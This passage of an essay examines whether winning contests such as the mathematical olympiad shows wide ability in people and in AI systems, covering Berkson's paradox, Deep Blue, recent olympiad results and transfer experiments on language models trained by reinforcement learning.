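The study behind the remark also had problems. Furrow (2017), a former engineering lead of Code Jam, Google's programming contest, says in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* that a team at Google built a model in the mid-2000s to find out which features of employees predicted good performance. The contest feature recorded whether someone had taken part in contests, not whether they had won, so the winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who had lost a regional round. The model could score a whole person, but the weight it gave a single feature meant little because the features overlapped. For instance, if a computer science degree already had a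 positive weight, the contest feature might get a negative one just to offset part of it.

Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote that the correlation had held in a small early data set and that "after gathering more data, the correlation went away". He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some false correlations and can then make up a story about them.

So there may never have been a negative effect to explain. Even a reliable finding of zero correlation among Google's employees would not show that contest skill is useless, because Google had chosen them. *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) explains this problem, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox.

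Suppose applicants are equally likely to score 1, 2 or 3 for contest skill, and likewise for other skill, with the two scores independent. There are then nine equally likely kinds of applicant, and the correlation between the two skills is 0. A company hires everyone whose total is at least 4, which excludes three kinds (1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 1). Anyone hired with a contest score of 1 must have a 3 for other skill, while someone with a contest score of 3 can have any score for other skill. Among the six kinds hired, the correlation is −0.5, although hiring changed nobody's skills.

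Now suppose that job performance is contest skill plus twice other skill, so that contest skill really does help. The table shows the averages.

| Contest skill | Other skill, all applicants | Other skill, hired | Performance, all applicants | Performance, hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Contest skill and job performance correlate at 0.45 among applicants but at exactly 0 among employees. The company caused the drop by giving contest skill too much weight in hiring. The correlation among employees would be negative if other skill counted for more than double in the job. If the company had counted other skill double when hiring, as the job does, and taken everyone with a score of at least 6, employees with the top contest score would have averaged 8 in performance and the others 7.

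Furrow thinks Google made this mistake in its early years. He compares it to a basketball team that hires half its players by scouting and the other half from a list of the country's highest jumpers. On that team, the best jumpers will be the worst players, even though jumping is useful in basketball. He says Google hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good finish in Code Jam and no experience.

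Norvig had described a similar pattern in an interview for the 2009 book *Coders at Work*, which *Interviewing* (2010) reproduces. He said one of the best signs that a new employee would succeed was having received the worst possible score from one of the interviewers. As the book's author, Peter Seibel, began to object, someone hired despite that score must have done well enough on something else, so the pattern doesn't show that bad interviews make good engineers.

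### What a win reveals about a person

A win is more informative about ability in other fields when we compare the winner with people in general, not with colleagues who passed the same selection. If two skills correlate at r and someone is z standard deviations above average in one, the best guess is that they are r × z standard deviations above average in the other. This assumes that the relationship is equally strong at the top of the range, which researchers can't easily check because so few people are there.

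A contest winner who is 3 standard deviations above average at the contest skill is about one person in 740. The chess and olympiad studies found a correlation of roughly 0.3 between contest skill and other abilities. At that correlation, the best guess is that the winner is 0.9 standard deviations above average at another ability, or better than about 82% of people. About one such winner in six would still be below average at it. Those studies covered people who had already been through some selection, so the correlation in the whole population may be higher. At 0.5, the best guess would rise to about the 93rd percentile.

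This calculation doesn't involve transfer. The estimate would be the same if contest training had done nothing for the winner's other abilities, just as a high IQ score is informative although taking the test doesn't make anyone smarter. The estimate depends on how contestants usually acquire their skill, and a contestant who became skilled through unusually heavy practice may be less able in other fields than the average winner.

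Selection and transfer therefore lead to different advice. An employer who prefers a former olympiad medallist for a job unrelated to mathematics may be making a sensible bet. Parents who send a child to olympiad training because medallists do well in life are assuming that the training transfers, and the medallists' careers are not evidence that it does.

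## Two arguments from human winners to machine winners

An employer can reasonably favour a former olympiad medallist because the employer knows roughly how people win medals. AI systems win them in a different way, so anyone who argues from human winners to machine winners has to explain why the two are alike. People often skip that step. Two such arguments are common, and they reach opposite conclusions. Both are easier to check when the missing steps are written out.

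Argument A concludes that a winning system is able at many things:

1. Among people, winning a hard contest goes with wide ability.
2. An AI system has won a hard contest.
3. Winning goes with wide ability among AI systems too.
4. So the system probably has wide ability.

Argument B concludes the opposite:

1. Among people, skill from practising one activity seldom carries over to distant ones.
2. Developers drilled the system on contest problems.
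3. Skill carries over no better in AI systems than in people.
4. The system has no other source of ability at distant tasks.
5. So the system's skill is narrow.

Both opening premises are about people, and both are true in a modest form. Contest winners tend to be better than most people at other things, though there are many exceptions. Trials with active control groups find almost no far transfer.

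Both can be true of the same person, which exposes a weakness in Argument B. Without its fourth premise, the argument would imply that a medallist is narrow even if she reasoned well before she saw her first olympiad problem. Even for people, the fact that skill doesn't transfer shows that a winner is narrow only if she has nothing else to draw on.

### Did the machine win the same contest?

Argument A's second premise looked weaker in 2025 than it does now. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that an olympiad score depends heavily on the conditions. If a team leader gave the students days instead of hours, let all six work together, steered them away from dead ends and submitted only the best answer, students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold. Tao said he would not comment on AI results if the developers had not disclosed their methods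 in advance.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Tao in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), agrees that the conditions matter when comparing AI systems. But he argues that nearly all high school students would still score zero with nearly all of that help.

The conditions were clearer in 2026. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), AI companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit answers by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules banned human help during the test and that the organisers graded its answers. Separately, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42.

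Machines have won, but Tao's point still affects what the win shows. A system that runs many attempts in parallel wins through the model and the computing power together, so its win isn't evidence about the model alone in the way a student's medal is evidence about one student.

### Chess programs and general intelligence

People have used Argument A before, about chess, and it failed. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

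In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match. Soon afterwards, Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's guess had failed, because IBM had built a program that could beat almost anyone "on the narrowest possible principles". It chose superb moves but could not answer a question as simple as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. A year later Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch.

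Hofstadter had already changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters' memory with William Chase, disagreed. He said Deep Blue did think, because it could recognise useless moves and discard them without searching further. The philosopher John Searle replied that Deep Blue was no more important than a pocket calculator. Argument A doesn't depend on who was right, because Deep Blue could only play chess even if it was thinking.

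Time's *How hard is chess* came close to stating Argument A, that perhaps Deep Blue had a mind because no human could beat the champion without significant intelligence. The essay answered that clever enough builders can make machines do things we thought only minds could do.

The AI researcher François Chollet gives a fuller explanation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is also the ability to learn many other things. That is why the first premise of Argument A holds for people. A machine can reach the same skill without that ability, because its developers can supply the skill in two other ways.

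One way for developers to raise a program's score is to put their own knowledge into it. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved picture analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests. Developers who do this have solved the puzzles themselves, so the score reflects their intelligence rather than the program's.

The other is to supply enormous amounts of practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has encountered with a good action for each, and in a new situation copies the action from the closest match. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, but nothing it had stored would help it play a different one.

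OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 shows how brittle this kind of skill can be. It beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

After Deep Blue, people looked for a harder game, and a technology forecaster quoted in the 1996 story suggested the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Three years later, Chollet knew of no use outside board games for AlphaGo or its successor, AlphaZero. People use planning and several kinds of learning to play chess or Go, but he argues that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

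The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, calls this mistake confusing performance with competence. A strong human player can explain why certain moves are good and teach someone else to find them, while chess programs of the time could only pick the move. Brooks says that when people hear an AI system has done one task, they credit it with general competence.

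### A general method and a general model

Supporters of Argument A have a good reply. IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess and DeepMind built AlphaGo only to play Go, but the systems that win olympiads are language models, which people already use for many kinds of work.

When OpenAI announced its International Math Olympiad (IMO) result in July 2025, its researcher Alexander Wei said that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". His colleague Noam Brown compared the result with earlier AI successes at Go, Dota, poker and the board game Diplomacy, where researchers spent years on a system that did little else. "But this isn't an IMO-specific model," he wrote. Willison (2025) collected their posts in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

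Brown knew those projects well because he had worked on poker and Diplomacy himself. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said AI now moves so fast that spending years on a single-task system is a poor use of time. The core IMO team had three people, and its final push lasted about two months. They had the model write proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs, because most reasoning can't easily be put into Lean.

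The interviewer, Sonya Huang, then asked whether being great at competition maths makes a model great at everything else, which is the question behind Argument A. Wei didn't say yes, but said that the team had aimed to improve reinforcement learning in general and was excited to use the new techniques in other domains. Brown said that building them into OpenAI's other models would take time.

OpenAI claimed to have a general method, which is different from having a general model. A method that works in every field can still produce a model that is good at only one. DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate copy of the program for each, and the copy that learned Go can't play chess.

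In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had explained why its system did so much better than earlier models. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to assume that the techniques would work on other kinds of problem.

Marcus and Davis also found OpenAI's proofs odd. For a geometry problem, the model turned the whole question into algebra and worked through more than 300 lines of it. Its prose read like a mathematician muttering through an unrehearsed talk, whereas earlier language models wrote smoothly. They took this as a sign that the system was not a standard language model, and so doubted that it would be as versatile as one. The proofs' style is weak evidence for this doubt, because training a model to reason for hours could change its style without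 narrowing its abilities.

Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson. He thought the medal mattered less than OpenAI's account of how it was won, although he added that nobody knew how much of this would generalise. However, Brown said that the work had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", so even if the model was not specific to the olympiad, its developers had given it special training in mathematics.

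Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Willison (2025) quoted that week, gave another reason for caution. Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought that AI might still struggle with long-term planning and consistency, which many jobs require and a contest barely tests, though he said developers might already have solved some of these problems. An AI could therefore win a contest without having those abilities. Human winners might lack them too, but we know from experience how often they do.

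### The two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known version of Argument B in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their effect on the economy lagged far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It apologised and introduced a second bug, and when he pointed that out, it apologised again and brought back the first.

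Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises all the techniques. The other thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are "much more like the first student, but even more", because developers collect every contest problem ever set, generate more from those, and train on all of them.

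NVIDIA's 1.2 million worked solutions illustrate the "even more." A student who spent an hour on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 600 years to finish them.

Practice time does vary widely among people, though Sutskever exaggerates the range. According to National Geographic (2014), a group led by the psychologist David Hambrick found that chess grandmasters had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours. The most practised grandmaster had practised about 29 times as long as the least practised, whereas one of Sutskever's two students practised 100 times as long as the other.

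Sutskever's analogy of the two students would work just as well if skills never transferred. We expect more from the second student because a good result after 100 hours of practice is hard to explain without unusual ability. Practice did not make the first student worse at anything, but 10,000 hours of it could explain that student's result by itself. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a drilled system's win is poor evidence of wide ability, but not the stronger claim that the system lacks wide ability. Sutskever himself said only that such skill "would not necessarily generalize".

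It is also unclear how heavily developers drilled the leading models. NVIDIA's researchers published their training recipe. Google DeepMind said it gave its 2025 model curated solutions and general tips on olympiad problems, and OpenAI disclosed less. Sutskever suspects that developers do some of this drilling unintentionally. Companies have teams that invent new tasks for reinforcement learning, and they get ideas from the tests they want a new model to look good on. If he's right, a model can get something close to contest practice even when nobody intends to train it for one.

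### Pre-training has no clear human equivalent

Patel questioned the analogy by asking what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", and that he had known one when he was an undergraduate. Patel then suggested that pre-training might be like the 10,000 hours of practice, except that the model needs no separate practice because the problems are already somewhere in the text.

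Sutskever replied that the main strengths of pre-training are that there is a huge amount of text and that developers don't have to think hard about which text to use, because it already includes much of what people think and do. He said it is very hard to work out how a model relies on that text, and added, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training."

Patel offered two candidates anyway: childhood, when people spend 15 years or so learning about the world before they do any paid work, and evolution, which shaped people's brains over billions of years. Sutskever saw some likeness to both but thought the differences were large. A 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, yet understands it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so well. But people also learn mathematics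 and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He concluded that people are better learners, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

If pre-training has no human equivalent, Argument B is weakened along with Argument A. The two students differ in how long they practised, but a model differs from both in having first processed far more text than anyone could read, so we can't infer from the students what it will be able to do after contest practice. Sutskever also said that more pre-training makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. By his account, a contest winner built on a pre-trained model has a source of wide ability unrelated to contests, which contradicts the fourth premise of Argument B.

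He could reply that this source is shallow and cite the model that kept swapping bugs as evidence. But that is a claim about how well models do other work, which we can check by looking at that work.

### Breadth without transfer

In people, heavy practice tends to produce narrow skill partly because it uses up time. The first student's 10,000 hours are five years of full-time work, and someone who spends them on programming contests can't spend them learning law. But an AI developer can train one model on contest problems, legal documents and customer emails, and every copy will have all of that training.

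Suppose work consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and learning one kind helps with four close neighbours and nothing else. A person with time to learn 20 kinds in a career could do at most 100. A developer who trains a model on 200 well-chosen kinds covers all 1,000. The model transfers as badly as the person does, but it can do everything on the list. Argument B's first three premises could all be true of that model and the conclusion would still be false.

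Patel described the choice between these routes in the same interview. If winning programming contests doesn't give a model good judgement about real software, developers can keep adding training tasks that do require judgement, an approach that needs no far transfer. Or they can look for a way of training in which learning one task improves performance on others.

Training has limits, because developers need examples to imitate or some way to score attempts, and some work offers neither. Training a system on one kind of problem may also make it worse at others. Marcus and Davis asked whether this had happened to the olympiad systems as they improved. Such a loss would be comparable to the student's lost time.

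Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new only to a system from tasks that are also new to its developers. A model that is broad only because its developers thought of nearly everything will handle the first kind but may fail at the second. People also lack most knowledge, as Sutskever pointed out, but they keep learning on the job. The model in the example can do a great many tasks but might still be slow to learn a new one, so whether it has general ability depends on what we mean by the term.

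### How much a win should change the estimate

The two students' story can be turned into arithmetic. The figures below are invented, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 10% of the entrants to a contest have wide ability, and that each of them has a 2% chance of winning, while each of the others has a 0.05% chance. Out of 100,000 entrants, 10,000 have wide ability, and 200 of them win. Of the other 90,000, 45 win. So 200 of the 245 winners have wide ability, and learning that someone won raises the probability that they have it from 10% to about 82%.

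Now suppose drilling lifts the chance of winning without wide ability from 0.05% to 1%. Then 900 of the 90,000 without wide ability win, and only 200 of the 1,100 winners have it. A win now raises the probability of wide ability from 10% to about 18%.

The general rule uses odds:

odds after the win = odds before the win × (chance of winning with wide ability / chance of winning without it)

Odds of 1 to 9 equal a probability of 10%. In the first case the ratio of the two chances is 40, so the odds become 40 to 9. In the second the ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9.

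Drilling changes how informative a win is only if it changes this ratio. If it also raised the chance for entrants with broad ability from 2% to 40%, the ratio would be 40 again, and a win would be as informative as before. Sutskever's argument therefore works only if drilling raises the chances of narrow systems by a larger factor than those of broad ones. NVIDIA's results fit this, since heavy contest training brought its small model almost level with a much larger one that had far less such training.

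A win could count against wide ability if narrow systems win more often than broad ones. Brown told Sequoia Capital that narrow AI can far surpass general-purpose AI in some domains, and chess is an obvious example. If a specialised chess program had a 10% chance of beating everyone and a general one had a 2% chance, a win would lower a 10% probability of wide ability to about 2%. At the olympiad, by contrast, general language models overtook Google DeepMind's specialised 2024 systems within a year. Those systems had needed people to translate the questions and had overrun the time limit.

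The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. It was close to zero for a chess program in 1996, but it may be above one half for a language model that already drafts letters and explains tax rules.

| Probability of wide ability before the win | After a win, ratio 40 | After a win, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 82% | 18% |
| 50% | 98% | 67% |

A contest-winning language model may well have wide ability, but mostly because of what it could do before it won.

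### Questions about machines

Experiments on people can't supply the remaining premises. They depend on facts about AI systems that researchers can measure:

- **Whether skill carries over better or worse in models than in people.** Tests of a base model before and after contest training would measure this.
- **Whether contest training damages a model's other abilities.** The same experiment would show this as a fall in the scores on distant tasks.
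- **Whether winning goes with wide ability among AI systems.** Psychologists have contest results and other test scores for thousands of people. The equivalent for AI would be scores for many models on contests and on unrelated work, including models that developers drilled heavily.
- **How well the winning systems already do at other work.** This sets the starting probability, and for a model that people can use, they can find out by giving it the work.

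## Transfer experiments on language models

Psychologists have to compare one group of people with another, but researchers can copy a language model before training starts, train one copy and give both the same tests. The copies start out identical, so abler learners can't select themselves into the trained group. Taking the first test also doesn't help with the second, since a model's parameters don't change while it answers questions. These experiments can therefore test two premises of the arguments from human winners, about how far a model's skill carries over and whether heavy practice damages its other abilities.

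### Practice on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after discarding solutions with wrong answers. They then tested all the models on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage scores.

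| Benchmark | Subject | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500 | Contest mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
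| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Medical exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores. Supervised fine-tuning raised three of the four mathematics scores nearly as much, but badly lowered the last four scores in the table, which measure abilities that need little reasoning. One test prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request first. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the email. The fine-tuned model spent more than 3,000 tokens going back and forth about what should come first, and never finished. It had been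 trained on solutions that deliberate at length, a style better suited to olympiad problems than to simple writing tasks.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a Transferability Index:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

index = 100 × average relative gain on the target benchmarks / average relative gain on mathematics

The relative gain is Payne's percent transfer for test scores, written as a fraction. After reinforcement learning, the relative gains on the four mathematics benchmarks are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 175.9%. The gains on the four benchmarks that need little reasoning are 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. The published index of 29.3 is the second average as a percentage of the first.

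Most of that comes from CoQA, the only one of the four whose score started very low. Without it, the average gain is 8.2% and the index is about 5. The CoQA score also seems to depend heavily on how a model presents its answer. A fully trained version of the same model scored 44.1 when it answered directly and 2.6 when it reasoned at length first.

The paper's results table for the other reasoning tasks contains mistakes. It gives 60.0 as the average of 57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2, but the correct average is 51.0. It also gives an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised fine-tuning, but the scores imply 83.9 and 85.7, so fine-tuning transferred slightly better on this measure. The fine-tuned model's ACPBench score is also 68.6, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Most of both indices comes from ACPBench, where the paper reports a score of 10.7% for the untrained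 model. That is very low for a multiple-choice test, and another team later measured the same model at 54.3%. Without ACPBench, the index is 15 for reinforcement learning and about −1 for fine-tuning.

Very low starting scores distort the index elsewhere too. The highest value that Huan and colleagues report for tasks needing little reasoning is 104.5, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests that mathematics training helped the model as much on distant tasks as on mathematics, but its CoQA score rose only from 0.3% to 1.3% and its HaluEval score from 1.1% to 2.1%, while its other two scores fell slightly.

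A rough version of the index exists for people. In the meta-analyses by Sala and colleagues, far transfer from working-memory training was 40% of near transfer across all control groups, and about 12% against active control groups. The figures for people and models aren't directly comparable because their units differ, but both shrink a great deal without the least reliable evidence.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models, most of them from other developers, and list the index for 15. On tasks that need little reasoning, it is negative for all nine that went through supervised fine-tuning and positive for five of the six that went through reinforcement learning. The groups had different starting points, which weakens the comparison as evidence for reinforcement learning. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions already trained to follow instructions,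 and none of the other six did. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 80.0 on IFEval after such training and 47.4 before it, so the fine-tuned models' scores had further to fall. The experiment on Qwen3-14B is better evidence because both copies started from the same point.

### What a control group means for a model

An untrained copy of the model serves as a passive control group. A model has no expectations that could raise its effort, but training can still raise its scores for reasons unrelated to the subject. The model may learn to finish its answers, to format them as the grading program requires, or to use a way of reasoning it already had. An active control group would be a copy that gets the same amount of training without the useful content.

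*OMEGA* (Dziri 2025), an Allen Institute for AI article, cites an experiment that did nearly this. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen models at random, or for wrong answers, and the models' accuracy still rose by more than ten percentage points. Dziri attributes this to the training bringing out reasoning patterns that the models had acquired in pre-training. Huan and colleagues also trained a Qwen model, so some of its gains may have had the same cause.

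In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to an active control. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions about other subjects. All three got the same kind and amount of reinforcement learning, so any gain from the procedure alone should have appeared in all of them.

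The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and programming but got worse on a set of legal, financial, medical and fact-checking questions. The copy trained on programming improved at programming and also got worse on those questions. Transfer was stronger from mathematics to programming than the reverse. None of the three copies made a statistically significant gain on the combined tasks outside its own subject.

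The third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of questions it had practised, which is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the structured kind, so practising it helps with mathematics, but that doesn't explain why the practice made the model worse at the questions it practised. The base model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so almost any reinforcement learning may have brought out some of its mathematical skill, much as random rewards did.

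Before training their own models, Hu and colleagues compared 18 published models with their base models on 16 benchmarks. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 percentage points on tasks in the subjects each model had trained on, and lowered it by 3.19 points on the rest. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on programming, but lost 0.27 points on the legal, financial, medical and fact-checking questions.

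Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subject they were trained on. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its subject and lost 23 outside it, while the 14-billion version gained about 25 points in its subject and 24 outside it. In the controlled experiment, too, training did not always lower scores outside the trained subject. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 points on everything else, a small but statistically significant improvement.

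Hu and colleagues conclude that practice in one subject carries over to others that use similar reasoning patterns. This claim is close to Thorndike's theory of identical elements and just as hard to refute. They try to make it testable by measuring how similar the models' written reasoning is across subjects. But similarity can't be the whole explanation if the same practice affects different models differently.

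### The same practice, opposite effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the mathematics problems that Huan's team had collected. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table shows some of the percentage scores.

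| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
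| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The Qwen experiment also nearly repeats the one by Huan and colleagues, with the same base model, almost the same problems and somewhat longer training. Scores on two of the four tasks that need little reasoning rose in the earlier experiment but fell in the later one. IFEval went from a slight gain to a 6.6-point loss, and HaluEval from a 5-point gain to a 6.7-point loss. CoQA rose sharply in both experiments, but the average relative gain on the other three tasks fell from 8% to about zero. The earlier finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves distant abilities therefore looks fragile.

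Part of the contrast between Qwen and Gemma may come from their starting points. Gemma's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been through pre-training. Gemma also learned little from the mathematics. Some of the eight reversals are tiny, such as Qwen's 0.2-point drop on one programming benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues explain their results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. A model first settles on a way to attack the problem, then executes it, and the chance of a right answer is the chance of choosing a strategy that can work times the chance of executing it correctly. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that succeed on training problems more likely. That preference spreads to new problems according to their overlap, meaning how similar the training problem and the new one look inside the model. With one training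 problem, the rule is:

chance of a strategy on the new problem after training ∝ chance before × (factor by which training multiplied its chance on the training problem)^overlap

The symbol ∝ means that the results must then be rescaled so that all the chances add up to 1.

Suppose a model reasons step by step on half its attempts at a training problem and answers directly on the other half. Training raises the share of step-by-step attempts to 90%, which multiplies the chance of that strategy by 1.8 and the chance of a direct answer by 0.2. On a new problem with an overlap of 0.5, the factors become their square roots, 1.34 and 0.45. If the model reasoned step by step on 30% of its attempts at the new problem before training, applying these factors and rescaling the two chances to sum to 100% raises that share to 56%.

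Now suppose the model executes either strategy correctly 80% of the time. If only step-by-step reasoning works on the new problem, its score rises from 24% to 45%. If only a direct answer works, its score falls from 56% to 35%. Both changes come from a shift in which strategy it prefers, since its skill at each is the same as before.

Overlap partly resembles Thorndike's shared elements, but in his theory more shared elements mean more help, while in this one more overlap means a bigger change, for better or worse. The harmful case resembles the fixation of Saariluoma's chess players, who missed the better move only while a familiar one still worked, so they hadn't lost the skill. By the same reasoning, a model's suppressed strategies should reappear if it makes enough attempts.

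Cheng and colleagues looked for such changes in Qwen's written reasoning on 240 questions, with 16 attempts per question before and after training. Another language model grouped the attempts by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question was to find the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. Before training, eight attempts used a fast search through a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two used a third method. After training, all 16 used the fast search, though the training had contained no programming problems.

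About 13% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. These strategies may be new, or the untrained model may use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

The researchers also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 16% to 33%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%. That drop is two problems out of 30, and chance could easily account for it. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the untrained model almost always failed, training raised the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

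The theory fits these results, but Cheng and colleagues haven't yet used it to predict them. They counted strategies for Qwen but not Gemma, and only on mathematics, science and programming questions, which excluded the tasks where Qwen's performance fell most. To predict the direction of transfer, researchers would have to measure the overlap beforehand and know which strategies work on the target task. Singley and Anderson did something similar for text editors when they listed the rules in advance.

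Some of the losses may also have little to do with reasoning. In one ToolUse question, the model had to call a program that looks up facts about axolotls. The untrained model made one correct call. The trained model made the same call, then invented the program's reply and called again, and the marking program marked its answer wrong.

With 5,000 programming problems added to its mathematics training, Qwen scored 30.2 on CodeContests, compared with 23.6 after mathematics training alone. Its ToolUse and IFEval scores did not recover, so the broader training helped mainly with programming.

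### When the usual method fails

To test for a similar weakness within mathematics, Dziri and colleagues trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on sets of 1,000 problems made from templates, then changed the problems in three ways.

The models improved by 38 percentage points on average on the kinds of problem they had practised, and by 19 on somewhat harder versions. But practice on difficulty levels one to four barely helped on level five. They also had trouble combining skills. Models that had learned both to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to solve polynomial equations did much worse on a problem that required using the result of one to do the other.

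In the last test, the practised method no longer worked and the models had to find another. Their scores were close to zero. The Qwen models would probably have failed these problems without the practice too, so the scores show that the training didn't carry over, not that it did harm. The water-jar experiments could show fixation because they had a control group that found the short cut easily.

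Dziri concluded in June 2025 that finding new solution strategies was still a largely unsolved problem for language models. That was a reasonable conclusion about small models and the leading systems of the time. A year later, systems from RedNote and Huawei got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the setters try to avoid problems that a standard method can solve.

### One problem in several forms

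Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, gave models the same puzzle in different forms, as psychologists had done with the Tower of Hanoi. The models had to find the shortest time for a job, such as cooking a dish, in which some steps can overlap and others must wait for earlier ones to finish. The researchers wrote each problem in plain language, as a network of numbered steps, and as a Python program with its input, all of which can be solved with the same calculation.

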